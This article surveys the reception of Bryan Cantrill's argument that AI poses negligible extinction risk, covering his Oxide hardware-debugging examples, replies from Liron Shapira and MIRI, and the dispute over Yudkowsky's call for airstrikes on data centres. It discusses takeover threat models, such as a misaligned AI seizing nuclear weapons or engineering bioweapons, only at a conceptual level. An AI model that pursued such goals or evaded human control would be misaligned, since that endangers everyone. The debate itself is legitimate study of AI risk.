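# Reception and criticism of Bryan Cantrill's case against AI extinction fears

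## What Cantrill argued in 2023

Bryan Cantrill is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Oxide Computer Company. According to his biography for the programming conference RustConf, he has worked for three decades where hardware meets software, at Sun Microsystems, then at the cloud company Joyent, then at Oxide. Cantrill (2023) explained in *The Cloud Computer* that Oxide builds a whole rack of servers, with its own network switch and all the software to run it, for customers who want to own the machines behind their cloud instead of renting them.

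Cantrill (2023) made his main case in *Intelligence is not Enough*, a talk at the Monktoberfest conference in October. He argued that AI will not wipe out humanity, because making anything new in the physical world takes more than intelligence. He had made some of the argument on a podcast in June, and he followed the talk with a blog post in November.

Cantrill was answering people who think AI could lead to human extinction. The chance of this is called extinction risk, as distinct from the risk of lesser harms such as biased decisions or lost jobs. A person's estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom). Most of the worry is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, would roughly match humans across all kinds of mental work.

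After the talk, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) stated the fear more fully. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would then be lethally dangerous. This problem is usually called misalignment, which means that an AI has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Some who share the fear want an AI pause, a government-enforced halt to the development of the most capable systems. Cantrill disparagingly calls the whole outlook "doomerism".

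### From a podcast to a talk

On 26 June 2023, in *Okay, Doomer*, a 71-minute episode of the podcast *Oxide and Friends*, Cantrill and his co-host Adam Leventhal gave what they billed as a rebuttal to AI doom-mongering and also described as a rant (Cantrill and Leventhal, 2023). Under "How we got here", the show notes list a tweet by Liron Shapira, a campaigner on AI risk who published a long reply to Cantrill a year and a half later. The next topics are Comet Hale-Bopp and Heaven's Gate, the religious group whose members killed themselves in 1997 in the belief that a spacecraft was following the comet. The notes later include a remark by Emmett Shear, the co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, about the "potential destruction of all value in the light cone", meaning everywhere that anything leaving Earth could ever reach.

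In their summary, the hosts argued that the hardware and systems doomers imagine are "incredibly hard to get right", and that AI should help engineers before anyone worries about human obsolescence. They also linked two earlier episodes about bring-up, when engineers first power on a new board and try to find out why it does not work. Later, in October, Cantrill took his evidence from the same work.

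Cantrill's June argument was more cautious than his October one. In June he asked AI to help first, which set a test that could change his mind if AI passed it. By October he was saying that AI cannot do engineering on its own at all.

Cantrill had planned the talk over the summer. He later wrote on social media that he had wondered whether doomerism would turn out to be a fad and leave him attacking a strawman. To his "surprise and dismay", he wrote, the opposite happened.

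### The argument step by step

The talk, like the podcast, opens with a tweet. Its writer, a self-described libertarian who had reluctantly come to support pausing AI, compared the technology to giving everyone on Earth a nuclear weapon and thought a 5% chance of annihilation was much too high. In his slides for *Intelligence is not enough*, Cantrill objected that the figure came with "zero methodology". He acknowledged that fear of technology is sometimes well founded and that new technologies often have unintended consequences. He was also alarmed by what the fear might justify, especially an AI pause, which he called "brazenly authoritarian".

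When people make their extinction fears concrete, Cantrill said, most of them tell one of three stories. A program gets hold of nuclear weapons, or makes a novel bioweapon, or develops molecular nanotechnology, which means hypothetical machines that build things molecule by molecule. He left nuclear weapons out, on the ground that serious people have been thinking about them since the atomic age began. In both of the remaining stories an AI has to make something new, and the argument starts there. Cantrill did not number his steps, but they run as follows:

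1. To kill every human, an AI would need weapons.
2. To make the weapons, it would have to do engineering, which means working within physical and mathematical reality to make new things.
3. Engineering takes resilience, teamwork, curiosity and drive as well as intelligence.
4. Computer programs lack these qualities.
5. So AI cannot engineer autonomously, and the extinction risk from it is "de minimis", too small to matter.

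To reach this conclusion, Cantrill set aside whether the AI would be misaligned, what would motivate it, what factories it would use, and how humans would fight back. That is reasonable, because if an extinction story needs every one of its parts, it is enough to refute one. But his conclusion then depends on steps 3 and 4, and he offers no argument from the other questions to a listener who doubts either step.

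On stage in 2023, Cantrill quoted his daughter's observation that AI has no arms or legs, said it was a deeper point than it sounds, and moved on. His argument then was about human character and did not rely on this point. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) gave this point as much weight as character, arguing that engineering also requires acting in the physical world and reasoning about it, which robots cannot do today.

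The evidence for step 3 comes from Oxide. Cantrill admitted that he could not speak to bioweapons or nanotechnology from experience, but he had just helped to build a new computer, which he considered "surely simpler than these domains". He argued that if intelligence was not enough for the easier job, it would not be enough for the harder ones. He described five problems that had nearly caused the product to fail. A processor would not start because of a bug in a voltage regulator's firmware. A network chip would not start until engineers changed one resistor, and then it started with some of its data lanes missing unless the team reset it twice. About 1,200 cards had the wrong part because someone had loaded the wrong reel into an assembly machine. Finally, a processor corrupted the operating system during installation by fetching data in advance.

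Each of these problems was fatal to the machine until somebody solved it. Cantrill said each was an emergent property, which no single part displays and which appears when the parts interact, often at the boundary between two of them. The documentation was missing or wrong, so careful reading misled the engineers. The fix was often something that "shouldn't" have worked. Cantrill added that a hyper-intelligent being would never have suggested such a fix, because on paper it was pointless.

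Much of the argument depends on that last remark. Cantrill pictures a superintelligence as something that reasons from the specification, and such a reasoner would get stuck if the specification contained a mistake. His engineers got unstuck by experiment. They connected pins that should have made no difference, and took a working network card apart piece by piece until it failed. The talk mostly addresses whether an AI could deduce the answer by reasoning alone, which is a separate question from whether it could experiment as the engineers did.

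Some of the five cases also support the list of virtues better than others. The data corruption is the best example. By Cantrill's account, a colleague with less expertise noticed that the corrupted addresses looked oddly alike and kept investigating, which can fairly be called curiosity. The network chip problem took a week of fruitless checking and then an act of desperation by an engineer whom Cantrill described as one of the most optimistic people he had ever met. The wrong reel of parts is a weaker example. The team found the cause in about 80 minutes by looking at the board, and although reworking all the cards in some 96 hours took a great deal of teamwork, everyone already understood the repair.

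Cantrill also drew on hiring to argue for step 3. Oxide selects people by its written values, and he found it "comical" to imagine an engineering team that hired on test results alone. Most people who have worked in a team will agree. But the comparison is among human candidates, who all fall within the range of human intelligence and need colleagues because one person can only do so much. It is weak evidence about a system far outside that range, or one that could run as a thousand copies.

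Cantrill gave the least support for step 4. He said that computer programs have no willpower, desire or drive, "let alone the deeper human qualities required", and remarked that he did not see AI having teamwork. He offered no test of an AI system. He also left it unclear whether he meant the qualities themselves or the behaviour associated with them. If engineering needs someone to try a twenty-first experiment after twenty have failed, a program that tries it is enough, whatever it feels. If engineering needs the inner quality, step 4 is easier to defend, but step 3 becomes much harder to believe, because a circuit board responds to what people do to it, not to their state of mind.

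The later objections dispute different steps. Shapira (2025), in *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, rejects step 3 outright. He summarises Cantrill as holding that success comes from teamwork, character and resilience, and answers, "I completely disagree." Other critics also dispute step 3. They accept that engineers learn by failing, but think AI could speed up the experiments so much that patience and optimism would matter less. Anyone who points to AI systems that debug difficult problems without help is disputing step 4, and therefore the conclusion.

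Other objections concern the weapons. Bensinger and colleagues argue that the danger comes from a superintelligence with the wrong goals, not from any one device. They treat the bioweapon and the nanomachine as illustrations, so refuting both would not refute their main claim. This challenges step 1. Step 2 also has a gap, because Cantrill set nuclear weapons aside, and an AI that seized existing weapons would not have to engineer new ones.

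### The risks he accepts

Cantrill applied "de minimis" only to the risk of extinction, while warning against a false choice between AI that threatens everyone's existence and AI that poses no risk. He expects AI to be an important tool for engineers and others. The dangers he sees, which he admits may feel mundane, come from existing institutions abusing AI, deliberately or by accident. On stage he named racism and economic dislocation, described AI as a force multiplier for problems that humans have always had, and complained that talk of extinction gives people a reason to ignore them. He was also unhappy with the optimists, and joked that if he did not stand up for humanity, the job would fall to Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist and AI enthusiast.

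For listeners who still feared extinction after hearing his argument, Cantrill recommended enforcing and expanding existing rules on bioweapons research, safety and self-driving cars. He apologised for how boring this was. It is a larger concession than it sounds, because people with a high p(doom) would also want tighter control of bioweapons research.

On 26 November 2023, Cantrill (2023) gave historical examples of these ordinary dangers in *What punch cards teach us about AI risk*. He had been reading Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust*, which describes how the Nazi state managed its information with IBM's punch cards and sorting machines. Following Black, Cantrill stressed that IBM did not cause the Holocaust, which would have happened without the company. But he argued that genocide takes organisation and communication, and that technology helps with both. His other examples were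 radio in the Rwandan genocide and Facebook in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.

Cantrill drew two lessons, one for prohibitionists and one for effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible. He argued that nobody should have stopped the development of tabulating machines in the 1920s, and that banning certain kinds of computer program would likewise mistake a human problem for a technical one. He called fears that AI will destroy humanity by itself "worse than nonsense" because they distract from the ways people may abuse it. But he blamed IBM for supplying the Nazis for profit, Facebook for ignoring the growing violence, and the United Nations for leaving Rwanda's transmitters standing. He accused effective accelerationists of refusing to consider any ill effects and considered them just as wrong as the prohibitionists.

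The punch-card analogy fits the harms Cantrill has in mind, but it cannot count against extinction risk. A punch-card machine has no goals, and the two sides disagree about whether an advanced AI would have any. People worried about misalignment will therefore say the analogy assumes that AI is just a tool, though it will seem apt to those who already think so.

The IBM case is also in tension with Cantrill's remedy, which is for society to be unafraid to enforce the laws it has. The law already forbids people to obtain fissile material or make a bioweapon, he wrote, whether or not ChatGPT told them to. Yet by his own account, a law was in place in IBM's case too. In 1943 a US Treasury investigator, Harold Carter, had plenty of evidence that the company was violating the Trading with the Enemy Act. He got nowhere, because IBM's chief executive, Thomas J. Watson, had supported the Allied war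 effort so thoroughly that no one in the United States could act against him. Cantrill takes the episode as a reason to enforce the law with more courage, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that existing law will restrain a company that a government needs. In *Fool's Expertise*, Cantrill (2026) still held his earlier view, agreeing with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that laws such as those on product liability can hold the leading AI laboratories to account.

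## Who welcomed the argument and who objected to it

Software engineers welcomed Cantrill's talk most warmly, and they liked it for what he said about engineering. The two who blogged about it did not mention extinction. The main opposing reply came from Liron Shapira, whose tweets had first brought the subject to Cantrill's attention.

The New Stack, a news site for software developers, published an admiring report on the talk on 10 December 2023. Cantrill shared the report on social media and hoped the talk could rebut people "who sow fear of an AI existential threat".

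### What engineers recognised

Eleven days later, the software developer Bardoloi (2023) recommended the talk in a blog post also called *Intelligence is not enough*. Bardoloi had given a conference talk in 2018 on whether AI would make developers obsolete, arguing that it would speed up the most mundane parts of the job and that people who solve large, complex problems had no reason to fear efficiency. Bardoloi never felt that the 2018 talk did justice to the subject, and called Cantrill's "the talk I wish I had given".

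Bardoloi read Cantrill as explaining why AI is "nowhere close to replacing us", which is a claim about jobs. Bardoloi did not discuss Cantrill's conclusion about extinction, and a reader can doubt that conclusion while accepting what Cantrill said about engineers.

Jim Nielsen gave the fullest account of what engineers saw in the talk in *Notes from Bryan Cantrill's "Intelligence is not Enough"* (2026). He stressed that Oxide's worst bugs had no precedent, and that what the team could find written about the symptoms was "actively incorrect". He repeated Cantrill's remark that a superintelligence would never have suggested the fixes. Nielsen concluded that curiosity and other human values had produced the breakthroughs, called the talk "a cogent case for the values of our humanity", and asked for more like it.

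When Oxide's processor would not start, the team checked the power with a tool from AMD, the chip's maker. Cantrill says the tool reported no problem with the power because it did not check for the one message that the faulty regulator was failing to send. Oxide also had trouble with a network chip that needed two resets. Older start-up firmware had been resetting such devices twice for years, but Oxide had written its own firmware and did not know to do the same.

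That second example also shows that Nielsen overstated the point. The double reset had a precedent in other companies' firmware, and the chip's maker confirmed that it went back 19 years. Oxide lacked a document that mentioned it.

On their June 2023 podcast, Cantrill and Leventhal told another story of this kind, from their time at Sun. The day before they were due to add DTrace, their tool for observing running software, to the operating system, a few old machines stopped booting. Leventhal had deleted one line too many while clearing out obsolete code, a change of roughly 10,000 lines. Cantrill first suspected his own riskiest work, because engineers naturally look in the parts of a system they know best. The team eventually found the mistake by reading the code. Cantrill told the story to show how small a defect can stop a whole machine, and programmers will believe him. It is weaker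 support for the case for human character, because a human habit misled him and careful reading solved the problem.

Engineers also recognised Cantrill's point about hiring. Nielsen imagined an employer saying of an applicant that "they can't work with anyone and they're incredibly unpleasant to be around", but offering them the job because they were so intelligent. He wrote that no one hires like this. He also repeated Cantrill's question about why people talk of superintelligence but never of super-teamwork.

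Cantrill has continued to judge AI by the values he hires for. His December 2025 guidance on using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, at Oxide weighed each use against values such as rigour, empathy and teamwork. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger who often links to Cantrill's writing, praised the guidance as "thoughtful". In April 2026 Willison quoted Cantrill on another virtue that LLMs lack, laziness. Work takes an LLM no effort, Cantrill argued, so it keeps adding code where a person with limited time would look for something simpler. This is a better argument than the one about willpower and drive in his talk, because anyone can check it by looking at the code.

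The mood among programmers may account for some of the enthusiasm. In early 2026 Willison wrote about "Deep Blue", a term he and the podcast's hosts had coined for the ennui, which can turn into dread, that many developers feel as AI moves into their work. Developers who feel this way will be glad to hear that their optimism and curiosity count for more than raw intelligence. The claim may still be true, but its appeal to them is a reason not to treat its popularity as evidence.

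In September 2026 Cantrill argued against AI researchers who predict catastrophe, saying that expertise in one field doesn't give anyone authority in another. The same rule further limits what the engineers' approval can show. Engineers can confirm that he describes debugging accurately, but they have no special knowledge of whether an AI could make a pathogen.

### The response to the posts of September 2026

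People who welcomed Cantrill's two September 2026 blog posts cared less about engineering than about who has the right to frighten the public. Cantrill wrote the first post after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade.

Willison linked to this post on 14 September and quoted Cantrill's view that the burden of proof lies with those who raise the alarm. He also quoted Cantrill's remark about AI and biological weapons from a recent podcast episode they did together: "Can we please have a biologist weigh in on this?" Willison is a regular guest on the podcast, so he is hardly a neutral observer, though he did not say outright that he agreed with the argument. He described Coxon's tweet as "confirming" that many Anthropic researchers believe AI could kill everyone. Cantrill saw the tweet as a way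 of spreading fear. Willison, judging by his wording, took it as information about what people inside the company think, and it could well be both.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2026) recommended the same post on Mastodon on 16 September as "good reflections" on AI experts and fear-mongering. He picked out the passage where Cantrill says that the public has to trust experts at some level, and that when experts sow fear, it travels faster than any evidence.

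A user called SamuelJohnson (2026) responded to the second post on 28 September, complaining about people who predict catastrophe "in domains they don't understand". The user wrote that "Cassandras walk among us", but the comparison fits poorly because Cassandra's prophecies came true. The user also thought utopians "just as foolish", which is close to Cantrill's own view.

### Liron Shapira's reply

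Shapira is an entrepreneur and investor who runs Relationship Hero, a counselling start-up, and hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, which is funded by donations and subscriptions. Introducing him on another podcast, Theo Jaffee called him one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety and said he was deeply involved in the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI. Jaffee also asked him how he lives with a p(doom) of 50%. On the funding site Manifund, Shapira describes himself as a "long time rationalist and AI x-risk [existential risk] alarmist".

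Before Shapira was known for warning about AI, he spent years mocking web3, a movement to rebuild the web around cryptocurrency. The two hosts, Cantrill and Leventhal, enjoyed this so much that Leventhal called him "our hero". Cantrill said that he came across AI doomerism by following Shapira on Twitter. He had expected people who saw through web3 to see through AI doom as well, and he was puzzled that Shapira believed in the danger while Marc Andreessen, whose firm was a big backer of web3, dismissed it.

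Cantrill was responding to a tweet in which Shapira quoted Twitch's Emmett Shear. As Cantrill summarised it, Shear expected an AI to master programming, then chip design, power distribution and everything else it needed to build itself a better computer. Cantrill complained that doomers had been vague until then, but now one of them had made a claim about building computers, which is Cantrill's own work. His case against extinction fears relies so heavily on circuit boards because he began by answering a claim about an AI improving its own hardware. By October he was applying the same answer to weapons.

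Shapira replied on 31 January 2025, some fifteen months after the talk, with a 65-minute episode in which he reacts to Cantrill's recording. He told listeners that he belongs to PauseAI, a volunteer organisation that the show notes of *Doom Debates* describe as the largest such group lobbying governments to pause the development of superintelligent AI. He therefore had a particular stake in the part of the talk about regulation and authoritarianism, and he gave it the most time, more than 14 minutes compared with about 10 for the Oxide case study.

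### Was Cantrill fair to the people he was answering?

Cantrill told the New Stack that the talk was "not for the AI doomerists", and he called their view a religion. In September 2026 he similarly wrote that his rebuttal would be "of little solace" to people with an unwavering fear of AI. He was writing for those who were hearing of the danger for the first time, and he assured them that their incredulity was warranted.

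Speaking to the undecided is reasonable, but they may never hear the other side from anyone else, which gives the speaker more reason to describe it fairly. Cantrill often made fun of it instead. When the tweet that opened the talk complained that nobody had offered a substantial counter-argument to extinction risk, he joked that nobody had offered one to Harry Potter either. He said that a fascination with intelligence comes from people who "don't get outside". In his slides, he objected that the tweet's writer used the word "serious" mainly to deride others, but on stage he then said that the fear was too absurd, at some level, to merit serious consideration.

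He was sometimes less harsh. He called the tweet's writer well-meaning, and he said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of shutting down advanced AI development, was "kind of growing on me". He recommended a long interview with Yudkowsky, but only so that his listeners would know what other people were hearing.

The comparison with religion goes back to the June podcast. Leventhal said that reading doomers felt like educating himself in flat-earth philosophy. Cantrill brought up the Leonid meteor shower of 1833, which set off a religious revival, and suggested that people are drawn to apocalyptic thinking. That may explain why people hold a belief, but a belief with a bad origin can still be correct, as the hosts' own example shows. When Cantrill admitted that he had fallen for apocalyptic thinking himself, Leventhal reminded him that he had correctly predicted the bursting of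 the financial bubble, though about five years early. Cantrill's point was that he had forgotten how well people adapt. That is a fair criticism of many forecasts of disaster, but it has less force against extinction because nobody would be left to adapt.

The September 2026 post raises a similar problem. Cantrill opened it by confessing that, as a first-year student, he and some friends had told a room full of people that a computer virus was spreading through their machines, and that some of them lost work in the panic. He compared this with the alarm technologists are now raising about AI, but he and his friends knew there was no virus. Cantrill did not accuse Coxon of lying, and thought Coxon had probably picked up the fear from someone else. Someone who sincerely believes in a danger may be wrong to announce it without good evidence, but that is a different fault from making one up.

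### The AI pause and the airstrike

Shapira's longest chapter concerns a more serious charge. Cantrill told his audience in 2023 that an AI pause would have to be authoritarian because it would restrict what a computer program may do. He said many people regard such restrictions as a violation of natural rights, and he called that "one step away from violence". He added that the rhetoric was already violent, because people were proposing to bomb data centres. He did not name anyone, but the best-known such proposal is Yudkowsky's, published in TIME on 29 March 2023.

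Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every graphics processor (GPU) sold, since these chips do most of the computation in training. He wrote that the countries in the agreement should accept some risk of nuclear war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it was found to be building a cluster.

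Cantrill's claim about bombing had a basis. Yudkowsky himself later used the word "preemptively" for the strikes he had in mind. But Cantrill left out that governments would carry them out to enforce an international agreement, after other measures had failed. He also conflated the airstrikes with the pause proposed in the open letter, which Yudkowsky had declined to sign. On stage, Cantrill described the pause as a halt to all AI research, but the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4.

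Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence in two notes he added in the following days. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force and that he had only been frank about the consequences. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force and said that calling a proposed treaty "violence" was hysteria. Cantrill uses the same word for the rhetoric on Yudkowsky's side. Yudkowsky also denied having suggested nuclear strikes, and said the nuclear risk he meant was that the other country might retaliate.

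The first part of this reply answers Cantrill's general point well. Cantrill wants governments to enforce the rules on bioweapons research, and those rules are also backed by force. If restricting a computer program is one step from violence, so is restricting a laboratory. The reply is much weaker on the airstrikes, because a country that never signed the treaty has not agreed to its laws. Yudkowsky conceded that most agreements bind only those who sign them, and that striking a country that hasn't signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

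The dispute has since become more heated. After an attack on property belonging to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the engineer John Alioto argued on *Doom Debates* in April 2026 that Yudkowsky's article was violent rhetoric and had helped bring about such an attack. Cantrill had voiced much the same worry in 2023. Shapira completely disagreed in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, writing in the episode notes that doomers do act as though the risk of extinction is urgent, but that they are not "calling for violence". The two men were partly arguing about different things, since an article can contribute to an attack that its writer never called for and would condemn.

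Yudkowsky invited his critics to argue that his treaty did not justify the force it would require. Cantrill could easily do so, since he thinks the risk of extinction is too small to matter, which would make almost any force excessive. But that objection to the airstrikes depends on his argument about engineering and adds nothing to it. He has a stronger reply that does not depend on his estimate. Yudkowsky would accept a risk of nuclear war because he thinks everyone will almost certainly die otherwise. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, like the writer of the tweet that opened the talk, could support a pause and still think that bombing another country's data centres would make the world more dangerous.

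## Can AI do the engineering that Cantrill says it cannot?

Cantrill bases his claim that AI "cannot engineer autonomously" on a handful of hard bugs, and he keeps coming back to one, a fault in a voltage regulator. He told the story at Monktoberfest in 2023 and twice more in late 2025, on a podcast and in a talk at the trading firm Jane Street. The later versions include details that change what the story supports.

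### The voltage regulator

To start, a server processor requests particular voltages from a regulator, the chip that supplies them, and waits for the regulator to confirm the change. When Oxide switched on its first board, the AMD processor began this sequence, stopped after 1.25 seconds, and began again.

The engineers suspected a power problem. They improved the few places where the power was good but could be better, but the processor still would not start. AMD told them it had never seen such good power margins. They then turned to what Cantrill called "almost blind experiments". The processor has a pin for resetting a keyboard, which a server will never have, and AMD's instructions allowed Oxide to leave it unconnected. AMD now wondered whether that pin mattered, so an engineer attached a fine wire to it and tied it down, but this made no difference. The team spent several weeks on dead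 ends like this, believing that the company would die if they failed.

Eventually one of the engineers looked at the messages between the processor and the regulator and noticed that the regulator never replied. It was setting the right voltage, but a bug in its firmware, the software built into the chip, kept it from sending the message confirming the change. AMD's testing tool did not check for that message. Without that confirmation, the processor reset itself and tried again. With corrected firmware, the processor started.

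Cantrill defines engineering in his slides as "the act of learning from failure". He took weeks like these as proof that engineering needs a human drive to keep experimenting that no program has.

In *Andreessen's Folly*, the Jane Street talk, Cantrill added that the regulator's maker, Renesas, had already fixed the bug. Its engineer told Oxide that they should have got in touch much sooner. Oxide had reasonably wanted to rule out its own mistakes first, but an earlier phone call might have saved them weeks.

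The story also fits badly with Cantrill's remark that a hyper-intelligent being would never have suggested the fixes. The experiments that looked pointless on paper, such as wiring up the keyboard pin, did not help. Comparing the regulator's messages with the protocol's requirements did, and a careful reader of the protocol could have suggested that on the first day. The network chip that needed two resets is a much better example for him, since nothing in the documentation would have led anyone to try a second reset.

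### Could a machine do what the engineers did?

Shapira spends nearly 29 minutes of his reply to the talk on engineering, with chapters on the Oxide case study, team collaboration, human attributes and AI's potential as an engineer. In the episode notes, he says he disagrees but does not explain why.

Cantrill has seen the reply and was unimpressed. In his 2025 podcast interview, he complained that a prominent doomer had fast-forwarded through the technical examples, which Cantrill considered the substance of the talk. He did not name the person, but the show notes for The Pragmatic Engineer's *The history of servers, the cloud, and what's next* (2025) list Shapira's video. If Shapira did skip the examples, the complaint is fair. The details matter because they can count against Cantrill as well as for him, as the regulator shows.

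The objection does not depend on Shapira. It begins with the point that a circuit board responds to actions, not feelings, so a program that kept running tests and following up on oddities would do as well as a persistent, curious engineer.

Teamwork is harder for AI to imitate than persistence or curiosity. Many copies of one AI could divide up the work and share each result immediately, but they would probably have the same blind spots. Cantrill values a team because its members think differently. In the 2025 interview, he described how someone who has just joined a call and is only half following will ask a naive question that turns out to matter. Developers could try to imitate this by mixing different AI models or by withholding the team's current theory from some of the copies. That might work less well than bringing in a fresh colleague, but the fresh perspective doesn't have to come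 from a human.

The last part of the objection is about speed. An AI could propose experiments, rank them by cost and likelihood, simulate some of them, and run the others through instruments or human technicians. Cantrill doubts it would know where to begin. In the interview, he asked what anyone could tell an LLM about the dead processor other than that it wasn't working. But Oxide's engineers knew little more than that on the first day, and they learned the rest by taking measurements. A fair test would give the AI the same measurements and let it ask for more.

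### How much would faster thinking help?

Suppose each trial takes one hour of thought and four hours of soldering and testing. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the hour of thought to 36 seconds, but the trial still takes 4.01 hours, and even instant thought could not get it below four. Working on several boards at once saves much more time, provided there are people to do the work and no trial depends on the result of another.

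| Who is thinking | Boards, each with its own technician | Trials per 100 hours | Speed compared with the first row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One engineer | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| AI, 100 times faster | 1 | about 25 | about 1.25 |
| One engineer | 10 | 100 | 5 |
| AI, 100 times faster | 10 | about 249 | about 12 |

The second row gives Cantrill some support, because an AI with one board and one person to handle it gains almost nothing from thinking faster than a human. The third row also supports him, because a human engineer with ten boards and ten technicians already gets much of the improvement. With the same resources, the AI is about two and a half times as fast as that engineer, who can plan only one trial an hour.

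The critics can reply that the table lists no limit of character, only boards, benches and staff, which an organisation can buy. They can also say that it leaves out the most important advantage of intelligence, choosing better experiments. If an engineer needs 20 trials and 100 hours to find a fault, an AI that needed only five trials would finish in about 20 hours on a single board. Oxide's regulator bug was a case like this. The team solved it with one look at the right messages, and could have wired up pins ten times faster without finding it.

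A different Oxide bug is better evidence for Cantrill. At Jane Street, Cantrill described a server whose ten drives all reset at the same moment every day or two. The cause was a power converter whose output occasionally dipped from 12 volts to just under 8 for a few thousandths of a second. Every other part tolerated the dip, so the drives seemed to be at fault. Oxide proved they were not by reprogramming the server to record the lowest voltage that the drives' power controllers detected. The converter's maker could not reproduce the fault at first, but later traced it to a circuit so close to its limits that small variations between components could push it past them.

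An engineer has to wait a day or more to see this fault once, and longer to be confident that a repair has worked. Thinking faster does not shorten the wait. Testing ten faulty machines at once would, but only about 3% of Oxide's servers had the problem, so finding ten would take more than 300 servers. Intelligence still helped, because recording the minimum voltage was a clever idea, but the waiting limited how fast the work could go. This is the sort of case Cantrill's argument needs, and he did not have it in 2023.

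### Software and physical work

AI has advanced much further in software than in hardware. By late 2026, AI agents often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

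That figure suggests that roughly one change in eight went through without a person steering it. This is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that AI cannot engineer autonomously, unless software doesn't count as engineering, and Cantrill can hardly say that after spending much of his own career in software. But the other seven in eight look very much like his picture of an engineer using a tool. The figure also doesn't distinguish between changes that a person had to rescue and changes that needed a brief instruction.

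Beckett (2026), in *A World Model for Operations*, explained why coding came first for AI. A computer can easily compile a program, run its tests and report a pass or fail, and it can do this a million times, so developers can train AI on the results. Beckett, a production engineer, argued that keeping live systems running is different because correctness has many dimensions and changes over time, and engineers often learn that something is wrong only when it causes an incident.

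Hardware problems fall on both sides of this divide. The regulator bug had a clear pass-or-fail test, because the processor either reset after 1.25 seconds or it didn't. The hard part was soldering the wire beforehand. The power converter was more like Beckett's live systems, since a day without a failure proved very little. An AI could therefore become good at the first kind of debugging well before the second.

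In the 2025 interview, Cantrill said Oxide had found no use for LLMs in hardware, though he allowed that one could interpret a recording of the signals between two chips. He added that hardware engineers already rely on software to check their layouts and simulate their boards, by which he meant that AI had little to add. But this also means that much of hardware engineering already happens on a computer, where an AI doesn't need hands.

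His exception also matters more than he suggested. Oxide's guidance on LLMs likewise reports that LLMs have debugged problems with I2C, a simple connection between chips, from a screenshot of the signals. The engineer who found the regulator bug did something similar when he looked at the messages between two chips and saw that one was missing. An LLM might have managed that decisive step, but it would not necessarily have found the bug, since someone first had to think of recording the messages.

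Robotic laboratories, where machines handle the samples and a program chooses the next experiment, would speed up the slow part of the example. If they cut the four hours of bench work to 24 minutes, one bench with a fast-thinking AI would run about 12 times as many trials as the engineer, without any extra boards. Robots are better suited to work that repeats the same few steps, such as mixing and heating samples, than to soldering a wire to one awkward pin. This weakens Cantrill's argument from computers to bioweapons, because a harder problem can still be easier to automate.

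### What Cantrill has said since

Cantrill has not withdrawn his claim that AI cannot engineer autonomously, but most of what he has written about LLMs since late 2025 supports a different claim, that people should not let them engineer autonomously.

Oxide encourages its employees to use LLMs, in guidance that Cantrill wrote in December 2025 and the company has since revised. It describes LLMs as "amazingly good at writing code", especially experimental or throwaway code, and urges more care the closer the code is to the product. Oxide is much less enthusiastic about using them for debugging. It says engineers should not rely on an LLM to find a fault, but can use it as "a kind of animatronic rubber duck". (Programmers sometimes explain a problem aloud to a rubber duck because this helps them see the answer.) Oxide says an engineer with a vexing bug has little to lose by trying an LLM, but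 may not gain much.

The main principle in the guidance is that an LLM is "but a tool" and whoever uses it is responsible for the result, because nobody can hold a program accountable. That is a sensible rule for a company that sells servers, but it has no bearing on extinction risk. Extinction risk depends on what an AI could do without supervision, and an AI can be dangerous even if nobody can hold it accountable.

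In *The peril of laziness lost*, Cantrill (2026) criticised the quality of what LLMs produce. His example was Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who had boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with them. All of DTrace, the software that made Cantrill's name, comes to about 60,000 lines, less than two days' work at that rate. The Polish engineer Gregorein inspected Tan's website and found that a single page load included several sets of testing code, a stray text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file. Cantrill admitted that all of this was fixable, but his deeper complaint, about laziness, was that "work costs nothing to an LLM".

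That line undermines his 2023 argument about drive. If work is effortless for an LLM, it doesn't need drive to try the next experiment or resilience to recover from the last one. Cantrill could answer that such a machine will waste expensive boards, just as it fills a program with unnecessary code. That worry is reasonable, but an engineer could deal with it by giving the machine a budget.

In the 2025 interview, Cantrill made the point about drive differently. He agreed with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, that people confuse LLMs with artificial intelligence, and that a prompt is not a goal. He said that a start-up whose members badly want it to survive has a goal, and that an LLM can help them reach it. This claim is narrower than the one in the talk, which was about computer programs in general. If LLMs are limited because they lack goals, a future system that has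 goals might not be so limited, and people who fear misalignment are worried about such a system.

Cantrill was relaxed about AI in *Software Is the Killer App for AI with Bryan Cantrill* (2026), an interview on the o11ycast podcast released on 8 April. He called LLMs a "power tool" and praised them as tutors that could explain even an operating system's kernel to a newcomer. He partly agreed with his host, Charity Majors, that software would be AI's best use. He also thought that talk of p(doom) had more or less dropped out of the language, as he had predicted, but five months later he was writing a blog post to rebut it.

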